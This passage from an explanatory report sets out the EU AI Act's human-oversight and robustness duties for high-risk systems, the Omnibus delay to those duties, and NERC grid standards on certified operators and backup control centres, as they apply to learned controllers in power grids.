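According to the draft, requiring a person to approve each action does not by itself change the classification. The guidelines will not settle disputes, because they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission (2026) acknowledges.

### Human oversight and robustness under the Act

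Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against over-reliance, reject its output and stop it in a safe state. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. For most infrastructure, pressing the stop button should start the fallback.

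Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their surroundings. Under the article, redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, may provide this robustness. A fallback is therefore one way to comply, but it is not compulsory. The article also sets no maximum miss rate, so a provider still needs something like a safety case to justify its choice.

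These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure. For AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Union attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

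Systems already on the market get a further exemption. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The Omnibus's explanation of this rule does not address retraining. A utility should retest a retrained network whether or not the law treats it as a new design.

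### Existing duties for grid operators

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes grid reliability standards that are legally binding in the United States and much of Canada, whatever software a control room uses. Its standard PER-003 requires certified system operators in real-time control positions. A utility therefore cannot leave those positions to a learned controller, even if the controller performs well in tests.

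NERC's standard EOP-008 requires a plan for losing the main control centre, with full backup running within two hours. Operators must test the plan every year, running the backup for at least two continuous hours. They could use the same exercise to practise operating without learned forecasts or advice. But a two-hour changeover is far too slow for a learned controller that acts every few seconds, so its fallback needs a much shorter time limit and separate tests.
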